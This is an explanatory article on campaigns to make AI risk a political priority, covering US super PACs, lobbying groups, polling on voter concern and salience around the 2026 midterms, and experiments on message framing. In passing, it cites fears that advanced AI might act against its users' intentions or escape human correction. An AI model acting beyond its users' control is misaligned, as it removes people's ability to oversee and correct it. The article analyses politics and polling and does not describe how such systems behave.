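# Making AI risk a political priority: public opinion, pressure and elections

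## How public worry about AI can reach government

People who campaign on AI risk try to make governments act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by changing what voters think, what they demand of officials and whom they elect. This campaigning grew out of warnings researchers issued in 2023. By the American midterm elections of November 2026, it involved pollsters, lobbyists, street protesters and election funds, and AI companies or their executives were funding both sides of the argument. Most of it is in the United States, with smaller efforts in Britain, France and elsewhere. People disagree about whether it works, and some who share the campaigners' fears think it does harm.

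The fears concern both what people might do with powerful AI and what the systems might do on their own. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, gave a mild version of these fears when it explained a gift to a campaign group. It said that criminals already automate cyberattacks with AI, that later models might help someone build a dangerous weapon, and that a powerful system might take harmful actions that its users neither intended nor could stop. Many campaigners go further and expect companies to build systems more capable than any human. They doubt that anyone could correct such a system if its goals were wrong, and they think people might then lose control of their future or die out. AI risk, in this sense, is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Most voters who dislike AI are thinking of proximate harms, which are nearer problems such as lost jobs, chatbots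 that harm children, or the electricity bills that come with data centres. Campaigners disagree about whether anger over these harms helps or hinders work on AI risk.

The main dates so far:

- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
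- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm.
- August 2025: Technology investors and OpenAI's president launched Leading the Future, an election fund of more than $100 million, to oppose politicians who in their view hold the industry back.
- 3 November 2026: The United States held its midterms, the first in which AI money and anger at AI both played a large part. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported.

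Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections. Its chief backers are OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025). Its main rival, Public First, supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards, and receives money from Anthropic and its staff. Two Democratic organisers started Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). The AI Policy Institute polls American voters and publishes policy research, and its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate lobbying group. ControlAI briefs lawmakers and advertises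 to the public in favour of binding rules on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. PauseAI organises protests to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. It does not let its members break the law, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

### From a message to a law

The campaigns rest on the theory that messages can change policy by raising public concern about AI, measured as the share of people who tell a pollster that AI worries them. Concern should then raise salience, the weight that an issue carries against other issues when people vote, donate or contact officials. Higher salience should change what officials expect to gain or lose by acting, and so lead them to change policy. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), by ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour, describes the campaigner's work as a pipeline of attention, information,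 persuasion and action. ControlAI uses advertisements to get the public's attention and cold emails to seek politicians' attention. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a second $20 million gift to Public First's non-profit as a way to "raise the salience" of the debate.

Raising concern about AI may be easier than directing that concern at AI risk. The AI Policy Institute's first poll, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), already found large majorities worried. But in *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy and a critic of the whole strategy, observes that many of the people most ready to attack AI regard it as a scam. People who think the technology doesn't work have little reason to want laws to stop it from becoming too powerful. Events also raise concern about some risks more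 than others. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (July 2026), a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, says that more officials became concerned because of the news about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws, than because of any open letter. The co-founder adds that those officials revised their views about cyberattacks, but not yet about engineered diseases or loss of control.

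Voters who tell pollsters that AI frightens them may still vote on rent or abortion because those issues are more salient to them. As late as the summer of 2026, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* that no candidate was definitively winning or losing on AI alone. Officials have little to fear from a majority that worries about AI but votes on other issues. The issue public, the minority who care enough about one issue to change their vote or attend a meeting over it, matters more.

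Officials also have to believe that the public concern they see is genuine. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues that a politician who meets 5,000 angry activists cares little about their votes and much more about the wider public mood they may reveal. If a funded campaign produced the activists, the politician can no longer infer that mood from them. In summer 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a moratorium on state AI laws, a form of preemption (a federal law or order that stops states from enforcing their own rules). Leicht attributes the vote to opposition that looked spontaneous. His claim that an organised campaign would have had less effect is a guess, though a plausible one.

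Finally, an official who wants credit for acting may choose one of the many measures that satisfy public demand for "AI regulation" without reducing AI risk. In the 2026 elections, for example, forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public anger there led to binding rules, but the rules concerned land and power supply. National legislatures have been slower. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asks why concern has not produced laws to match, and cites a stalled AI bill in Britain and the European Union's delays to its AI Act.

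Influence also runs from politicians to voters. Leicht notes that voters often start paying attention to an issue because politicians raised it first, so a senator who takes up AI for his own reasons can do more to make voters think about it than a year of advertisements.

### Why officials respond at all

Legislators need votes to keep their seats and money to win those votes. A group with a large fund can also influence members it never attacks, if they have seen it attack someone else. Party leaders matter because they hand out committee posts and decide which bills reach a vote. A legislature can deal with only a few large bills in a session, so a large AI bill has to take the place of another.

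In 2026, candidates of both parties faced competing pressure from rich AI groups and anxious voters, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Innovation Council Action, a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their loyalty to President Trump's AI agenda and base its spending on the scores. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at a progressive advocacy group, told reporters after the election that lawmakers would fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI money. He has an interest in that being true, but at least one case supports him. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose.

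Passing a law in response to public worry takes the support of many officials, but a determined, well-funded lobby can block it by keeping only a few on its side. A federal bill has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and avoid a presidential veto, and its opponents need to win at only one of these steps.

Some members of Congress read the 2026 results as an instruction from voters. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* quotes Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, as saying that the new Democratic majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". That is a real response to voters, but it concerns corporate power and could lead to hearings and subpoenas without any rule on dangerous models.

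### Three routes

Campaigners can try to change opinion, press the officials already in office, or change who holds office.

Work on public opinion is slow and its effects are hard to trace, but it limits what everyone else can do. The CeSIA co-founder gives the example of child safety, which dominates the AI agenda in several countries because the public cares about it, although experts never ranked it first. Much of this work goes into choosing a frame, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first.

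Between elections, people can press sitting officials through briefings, letters, phone calls and protests. Alfour reported in February 2026 that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 supported its campaign. A backbencher risks little by declaring support, so the figure is better evidence of access than of coming legislation. The effectiveness of this approach also depends on the constitution. British ministers sit in Parliament, and backbenchers can force a government to act. In France, according to the CeSIA co-founder, the two or three people who matter for AI work in the executive, and a well-briefed adviser to a minister is far more valuable than an ordinary member of parliament.

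Changing who holds office is the best-funded route. Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and rewarding allies in both parties. Public First was founded to counter this. AI safety donors most want a champion, a legislator who makes AI risk a first priority rather than just voting the way they want. Wiener, whose bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, will enter the House in 2027 after a campaign that Public First supported.

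### The American legal vehicles

US law classifies political spending by the kind of organisation doing it. The numbers in the names of the non-profit types refer to paragraphs of the tax code.

| Vehicle | Money in | Election work | Donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate committee (federal) | At most $3,500 per person per election in 2025–26; the primary and the general election count separately | Runs the candidate's own campaign | Public above $200 |
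| Super PAC | No limit, from people, companies or unions | Unlimited spending for or against candidates, but no gifts to them and no coordination with them | Public |
| 501(c)(4) non-profit | No limit | Some, if it is not the group's main activity; may lobby freely | Usually private |
| 501(c)(3) charity | No limit; donors can deduct gifts from their taxes | None for or against any candidate; may do research, polling and limited lobbying | Usually private |

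Large operations combine several of these. Leading the Future has two affiliated super PACs, one for each party, and an advocacy arm, Build American AI. Public First has three super PACs and a 501(c)(4) non-profit, Public First Action. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, such a non-profit can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and criticise their record on AI. As long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it escapes most of the disclosure required of a super PAC.

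The combination also weakens the disclosure that remains. Axios found that in the second quarter of 2026 Public First Action, a non-profit, sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats. The super PAC has to name Public First Action as the donor, but Public First Action does not have to name its own donors, and in the spring Anthropic was the only one it had disclosed. Anthropic says that nobody may use its $40 million to influence an election, but a gift that pays for a group's policy advertising can still free other donors' money for candidates.

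### The case for quiet expert work

Some of the people most worried about AI want less mass politics around it. Leicht makes their case at greatest length. He argues that once an aspect of AI becomes a mass issue, policy on it depends on the economy and the public mood rather than on the policy's merits. Politicians attach AI to whatever they already campaign on, as Senator Bernie Sanders does with his fight against corporations and Senator Josh Hawley with his quarrel with the large technology firms. Leicht finds this acceptable for some questions, and thinks it may be necessary for redistribution after job losses, since nothing so large passes without public backing. He sees rules for the most capable models differently, because a law that is nearly right can be worse than no law. A heavy-handed law might lead companies to keep their strongest systems for internal use, where the public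 has less control over them. He therefore wants experts and officials to settle such rules early, before politicians have positions to defend.

He also doubts that a movement's demands would stay right for long. Movements hold together around fixed demands, but the useful demands in AI safety change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have been asking for something unworkable by 2025. People who joined because of jobs or dislike of big technology firms could also turn the movement toward other goals. In *The Flood* he gives an example of what he fears. A draft federal bill combined real safety gains with preemption of many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings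 and left out the safety provisions.

About 70% of CeSIA's work, according to its co-founder, consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. Newcomers tend to arrive with a prepared speech about catastrophe, which the co-founder calls a bazooka. The co-founder says it works better to ask what an adviser is struggling with that month and send a short note on it. Months later, the adviser calls with a question closer to AI risk, and by then trusts the answer.

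Transformer lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act as results of insider work. It notes that these results were fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Advisers lose their jobs when governments change, and few people defend a rule that most voters have never heard of. Alfour also argues that when insiders count how often official documents cite them, the count may show only that they have adapted to officials, because officials cite what they already found acceptable. The CeSIA co-founder reports this criticism and takes it seriously. The co-founder has since dropped an earlier claim that the general public has no power, and now uses a French poll with nine-to-one support for "red lines" on AI to tell advisers that they can act without political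 risk.

Quiet work also faces the democratic objection that it postpones the public's say on a matter that may affect everyone. Leicht admits that this troubles him, but he answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the record afterwards.

The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Leicht accepts that a loud public is good at stopping things, as it was with the moratorium, but he denies that it can produce a precise law. He wants industry to see the prospect of populist anger as a reason to compromise now. His plan assumes that companies will agree to meaningful rules while few voters are watching, which is equally uncertain. Leading the Future says it favours a national framework for AI, but the framework its backers have sought would block state laws, and they committed more than $100 million to the fight before most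 voters had begun to pay attention.

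## Measuring how much voters care about AI

The share of Americans who cared about AI in 2026 ranged from 1% to 86%, depending on the question. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because some questions measured concern and others measured salience, meaning how important voters consider AI relative to other issues. A campaign that mistakes concern for salience will promise candidates votes it cannot deliver, and may spend money persuading people who already agree. The industry's lobbyists can make the opposite mistake and treat a low ranking for AI as proof that voters will accept whatever Congress does.

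### Concern without salience

The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not list AI in their top two.

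If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI in their top two, then only about 2% both expect it and rank AI. Another 4% ranked AI but did not call extinction likely, so something else about AI must matter to them. Voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely to rank AI (2 in 27, or 7%) than voters who did not (4 in 73, or 5%). Since the published figures are rounded, the true difference could be a little larger, or there could be none. This weakens the case for trying to get people to vote on AI risk by convincing more of them that AI might kill everyone.

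Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. He compares AI with abortion before 2022, when polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but were little help in predicting how badly it would hurt Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, worries that only a crisis would make AI salient in the same way.

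Many respondents who call extinction likely may instead be expressing general unease, not making a forecast they would act on, since the answer commits them to nothing. The poll cannot show whether this explanation or Jain's is correct. If Jain is right, a campaign should prepare for the moment when opinion moves. If the answers are mostly unease, far fewer than 27% of voters hold a belief that an event or an advertisement could prompt them to act on.

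### Four ways of asking

Questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a single statement usually produce the highest figures. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. In the same survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Survey researchers know that some people agree with almost any statement, particularly on subjects they have thought little about. The format also does not require people to weigh a proposal against its drawbacks, and the off-switch statement did not specify how the switch would work.

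A forced-choice question asks people to choose between two positions. This removes the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed, but the result depends on the rival position. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, using five forced choices and three questions about whether people supported or opposed a single proposal. Support was highest, at 78% to 8%, when the alternative to mandatory standards was no regulation. It was lowest, at 59%, when the institute asked whether people supported federal national-security testing of the most capable models.

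Local data centres provided the cleanest test, because the institute worded the option to ban them identically in both questions. The ban won 57% support when the alternative was allowing data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was allowing them with AI guardrails. The format of a question seems to matter less when its content stays the same. Three questions about government review of powerful models, each in a different format, drew 65%, 65% and 68% support.

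Pollsters get closer to measuring salience when they ask how important an issue is to someone's vote. But if they ask about each issue separately, a voter can call all of them important. In the November exit polls, a majority called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. That majority is less impressive given that about nine in ten named living costs and corruption as major factors, according to CBS News (2026).

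AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, found a similar gap when it asked registered voters about priorities for the next Congress. About 4 in 10 wanted new AI laws to be a high priority, according to KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026). That put AI level with investigating the Trump administration and ahead of ending military aid to Israel. But 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living, and 7 in 10 of ending the war with Iran. For questions like these, the order of the issues is more informative to a campaign than the percentages.

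Asking people to name their top issues forces them to leave something out. The limit is strict in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), where 1,004 people in the likely electorate had to pick the "biggest issue facing the country today" from 16 options in random order, and then the second biggest. Results depend heavily on how many issues people can pick. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) describes a poll that let 3,000 midterm voters choose five issues, and 60% of them included inflation and the cost of living. In a J.L. Partners poll that seems to have allowed only one choice, 33% chose either living costs or the economy, and no other issue rose above 9% (Yeni Şafak, *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms*, 2026).

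The share of people who choose AI drops quickly as poll questions allow fewer answers. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks Americans to name policy priorities for the president and Congress. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports its September result. In October, NBC asked voters to name the most important issue facing the country. After the election, Cygnal, a Republican firm, asked people what had driven their votes. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, described the answers at a Newsweek event covered by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

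| What people had to do | Where the figure appears | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree that Congress should ensure the loss-of-control risk is addressed | AI Policy Institute, June | 84% agree |
| Choose between required and voluntary review of the most capable models | AI Policy Institute, June | 65% choose required |
| Rate AI data centres as a factor in their vote | Reason, November exit polls | A majority say crucial or major |
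| Rate new AI laws as a priority for Congress | KSAT, October, AP-NORC poll | About 40% say high |
| Name priorities for the president and Congress | Boudreau, September | 16% |
| Name two top issues | Jain, May–June | 6% |
| Name the country's most important issue | Reason, October, NBC poll | 3%, for AI data centres |
| Say what drove their vote | Mills, November, Cygnal poll | 1% |

The number of choices explains only part of the fall. Some of these pollsters asked about AI and others about AI data centres, and people can think an issue is important for the country without letting it affect their vote. Still, the table roughly shows which question suits which purpose. Someone drafting a bill learns most from a forced-choice question whose second option is what opponents actually propose. Someone who wants to know whether a legislator should fear losing votes needs a top-issue question,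 asked repeatedly in the same words.

### How opinion has moved

By September 2026, 16% of people in Navigator's polling named AI as a priority, more than double the share in December 2025. Boudreau adds that AI still ranked far below the cost of living and jobs. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number of Americans want the president and Congress to give AI priority. The same October survey found 66% in favour of more regulation, up from 60% in December, and only 12% in favour of less. Most people already wanted more regulation at the end of 2025, and the share who thought it urgent has since grown proportionally more than the share who wanted it.

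How much people like AI is separate from how much they support regulating it, and the two can move in opposite directions. In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. In the first days of October the figures were 46% and 45%, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Navigator normally polls about 1,000 people, so part of that change may be chance. But support for regulation was high in the October survey, even though favourability had recovered. People do not have to hate AI to accept rules for it, and a campaign should not treat falling favourability as growing support for its bill.

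AP-NORC's October poll is the best independent measure of concern about control of AI. KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans in the poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. No AI safety group wrote that question, and the result is close to the AI Policy Institute's 84%. However, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers. The poll again asked about importance, so people could want both without having to choose between them.

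AP-NORC has also tracked worry about AI's effect on the environment. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% were extremely or very concerned in 2026, up from 41% a year earlier. The question concerns an immediate harm, so the rise doesn't show how many more people fear losing control of AI.

Two polls found opposite age patterns in concern about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In AP-NORC's poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. The pollsters asked different questions and recruited respondents differently. The institute bought its sample from online panels that anyone can join, while AP-NORC normally recruits its panel from randomly selected addresses.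 AP-NORC's method is stronger, but a campaign deciding which age group to target would be unwise to rely on either result alone.

### Reading the exit polls

The exit polls started an argument about whether 2026 had been an election about AI. A writer in Reason argued that it had been about data centres. He conceded that NBC's 3% was small, but pointed out that nobody would have named data centres as a top issue in 2024. He also argued that voters dislike data centres chiefly because they expect them to raise electricity prices, so some of the anger shows up in polls as worry about the cost of living. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also links the issue to power bills. This is a fair point about data centres, but anger over electricity bills does little to build support for action on AI risk, because a law on testing dangerous models would not lower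 those bills.

Buchanan's 1% and the exit polls' majority are compatible, because a voter can truthfully call data centres a major factor and still have decided on prices. Many Republicans seem to have done something similar. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most of them opposed having a data centre built in their area, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Local ballots that offered the issue by itself let people act on their opposition without giving up anything else they cared about. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 such contests, by Mills's count. A ballot measure is in effect a forced choice with legal consequences, so a landslide in one is weak evidence of how the same voters would choose between two candidates.

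Exit-poll figures from different networks may also come from a single survey. CBS News explained in 2025 that one company, SSRS, polled for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. If that arrangement continued, the 2026 figures that CBS and NBC published come from the same interviews and count as one piece of evidence.

In a poll of Americans by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), published two weeks before the election. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres, a figure that has wrongly circulated as the share who think AI harms society. CBS News reports that most voters in the exit polls saw AI doing more harm than good. Because the two surveys used different wording and covered different groups, they cannot show whether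 opinion changed between October and November.

### What questions about data centres leave out

The exit pollsters asked about "AI data centers", so the answers mix opinions about AI with opinions about the buildings. Voters who called them a crucial factor might have been thinking of noise, electricity bills, lost jobs, surveillance or an AI that escapes human control, and a few may have wanted more data centres. The figure also leaves out people who fear AI but don't object to data centres.

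Open questions give some idea of why people oppose data centres. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Even that category covers more than AI risk, since people can distrust an industry over privacy or layoffs.

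Focus groups suggest a vaguer feeling. Participants told Buchanan that data centres were "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the same event that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. These voters were describing their own lives, so an AI safety campaigner who hears the word "control" may wrongly assume that they agree with the campaigner.

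The AI Policy Institute's data-centre experiment has the same weakness. The institute concludes that voters oppose data centres without rules, rather than data centres in general. But the "guardrails" that cut support for a ban by 19 points included safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks and job protections such as retraining for workers. The result would look the same if everyone who changed their answer cared only about the retraining. To measure support for rules on extreme risk, a pollster would have to offer each protection to a different random group and compare the results.

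### When a sponsor writes the question

The AI Policy Institute wants binding rules on advanced AI, and the wording of its questions favors that position. In the question where 78% chose mandatory standards, that option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI from evading human control. The alternative placed all the responsibility for illegal activity on users, a position few people in Washington defend. Even Leading the Future says it wants a national framework. The choice between required and voluntary review is closer to what legislators actually dispute. Respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%, which is still a large majority but 13 points below the headline figure.

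A sponsor can also influence the result after the interviews by choosing which answers to add together. The institute asked whether states should be free to regulate AI. Half of voters would let them do so until Congress passes federal rules, 20% would let them do so indefinitely, 16% would bar them entirely and the rest were unsure. The report adds the first two groups and says that 70% want states to keep some authority. An industry group could just as correctly add the first and third and say that 66% would let federal rules take over, now or later. The report also says that every oversight measure the institute tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, though elsewhere it gives their support for government-led standards as 61%.

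Despite these problems, the polls are evidence of majority support for AI rules. The institute published its full wording, so critics can check it, and even its least favourable version drew 59% support. Navigator, which found 66% support for more regulation, and AP-NORC, which found 8 in 10 in favour of human control, are both outside the AI safety movement. But the questions left out trade-offs, so the figures don't show how many people would accept higher prices, slower medical research or a Chinese lead in exchange for the rules they favour. Opponents of a real bill would spend heavily to tell voters about those drawbacks.

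### How many votes an issue public can move

Top-issue questions give a rough count of the issue public for AI. They miss people who write letters or donate money over AI but would name the cost of living as their top issue, and they include people who rank AI highly but would never abandon their party over it.

They also find too few people to describe reliably, so campaigners know little about the voters they most need to understand. In The Argument's large sample, 6% is about 180 voters. In an ordinary poll of 1,000 it would be about 60, and any estimate of what those 60 want would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Even in the larger poll, only about 60 people (2%) both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two.

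A simple illustration shows what such a group might do in an election. Suppose that 6% of voters rank AI highly and that a tenth of them switch sides because of it, all in the same direction:

- Votes that move: 6% × 10% = 0.6% of all votes.
- Change in the margin: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points, because each switcher takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

In a House race with 300,000 votes, 1,800 people would change sides and the margin would change by 3,600.

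Every assumption here is open to dispute, and most of the likely corrections would make the effect smaller. If a quarter of the switchers went the other way, the change in the margin would halve to 0.6 points. Using Cygnal's 1% instead of The Argument's 6% would give a change of 0.2 points, and counting only the 2% who expect extinction and rank AI highly would give 0.4 points.

A tenth is also a high rate of switching over one issue. J.L. Partners found that 8% of Trump's 2024 voters moved to Democratic candidates in 2026, for all reasons combined and in a landslide year. The firm attributed about 70% of the Democratic gain to turnout, since 35% of Trump's 2024 voters stayed at home, against 22% of Kamala Harris's. AI could also affect turnout, but a supporter who stays at home changes the margin by one vote, half as much as one who switches to the other party.

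A shift of 1.2 points would decide only very close races. In 2024 it could have reversed the Senate results in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, each decided by less than one point, and some House results, such as in Iowa's first district, where 799 votes separated the candidates. It would not have saved Ohio's Sherrod Brown, whom the cryptocurrency industry targeted and who lost by more than three and a half points. It also would not have changed who controls Congress in 2026, when J.L. Partners estimated that Democrats led by 13 points nationally. The same number of committed voters has more influence in a primary, where turnout is lower and the candidates often agree on the issues that dominate a general election.

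## Choosing what to tell the public

A campaign on AI risk can open with extinction or with more immediate harms such as lost jobs, or it can use an immediate harm to introduce the risk of catastrophe. In experiments between 2024 and 2026, opening with extinction worked badly with general audiences, although people who read or heard the whole argument took the danger somewhat more seriously on average. It matters more whether people who are angry about jobs or chatbots go on to support laws to prevent catastrophe, and the experiments so far offer only indirect evidence on that.

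### The case for each opening

The best argument for leading with extinction is that people ask for laws that address the harm they fear. A parent who fears for a child wants age limits on chatbots, and a worker who fears dismissal wants retraining. Politicians can grant both without regulating the most powerful systems. Only people who understand that a system might escape its makers' control have a reason to demand a law about control, or to notice when a bill leaves it out. Leading with extinction has also worked with a small but important audience, the British lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign. Some campaigners also think it dishonest to lead with a harm they care less about.

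The case for campaigning on near-term harms starts from the low priority voters give AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that campaigns can raise it by talking about jobs and children, which voters already care about. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise people over AI. The four expect the resulting laws to overlap with those needed for AI safety. After a teenager's suicide, for example, a legislature might require safety tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection, and regulators could later apply the same powers to catastrophic dangers. The authors admit that politicians might stop at age limits.

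Campaigners who want to link AI's long-term risks to its immediate harms point to the climate movement. Transformer credits that movement with making a global problem tangible by tying the long-term risk to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that concern about one danger from AI rarely crowds out concern about another. But a message that links the two takes longer to explain, and most advertisements have room for only one step of the explanation.

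### Why extinction may be hard to hear

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the extinction frame fails. According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of death, so they may dismiss a message that says everyone will die. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of ever faster AI progress feel unrealistic. And they engage most with things they can relate to their own lives, and an unprecedented machine takeover is hard to relate to.

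The researchers took these ideas from work on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has tested them on AI messages. The claim about death is the weakest. Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories tried to reproduce a classic result of the theory, did not find the effect. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is also hard to reconcile with the claim, because it showed a nuclear war and the researchers themselves count it as successful campaigning. They explain the exception by saying that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of the Second World War. That explanation supports the point about personal experience but undermines the one about death, because the film reminded people of death as bluntly as any message about AI.

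Disbelief would explain the same failure more simply. In surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, both experts and the public think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The difference matters to campaigners because better evidence will not help much if people are avoiding the thought of death, but a real incident should help a good deal if they just find the story implausible.

Stories about individual victims can also make catastrophe less abstract. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, stories about one identifiable victim of AI raised concern more than statistics about the same harm did. The most compelling story was a fictional one about a person killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

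### When messages compete

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent saw each message about three times, and the researchers calculated scores from the choices.

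Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well and varied least, so a campaign using that theme runs less risk of choosing a weak message. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second last in most demographic groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes. The weapons messages had modest scores and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Weapons built with AI's help are also an AI risk, and Americans seem readier to act on a catastrophe that people cause with AI than on one that AI causes by itself.

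This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six work. It also can't show whether any message is better than saying nothing. The researchers' focus groups suggest a problem with the top-ranked theme, jobs. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is encouraging, but the overall figure alone can't show which harm persuaded people to sign, or how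 many would have signed without reading anything.

A score of 14 means that extinction moved the average participant least among the harms in the trial. It does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. It also gives no idea of the size of the effect, because an index with its top item at 100 shows only relative positions. Suppose such an index compares how much each text adds to petition signing:

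| Invented example | Sign after a neutral text | Sign after the environmental text | Sign after the extinction text | Extinction's index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong messages | 20% | 30% | 21.4% | 14 |
| Weak messages | 20% | 21% | 20.14% | 14 |

A campaign has good reason to switch to the environment text in the strong case, but in the weak case neither text is worth paying to distribute. If zero on the index doesn't mean "no effect", even the claim that the environment text works seven times as well as the extinction text is wrong.

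The Seismic and Social Change Lab results measure broad appeal, and averages like these can also hide a committed minority. A frame that didn't interest 98% of people but turned the other 2% into regular activists would score badly in both experiments, yet it might still be the best way to build an issue public.

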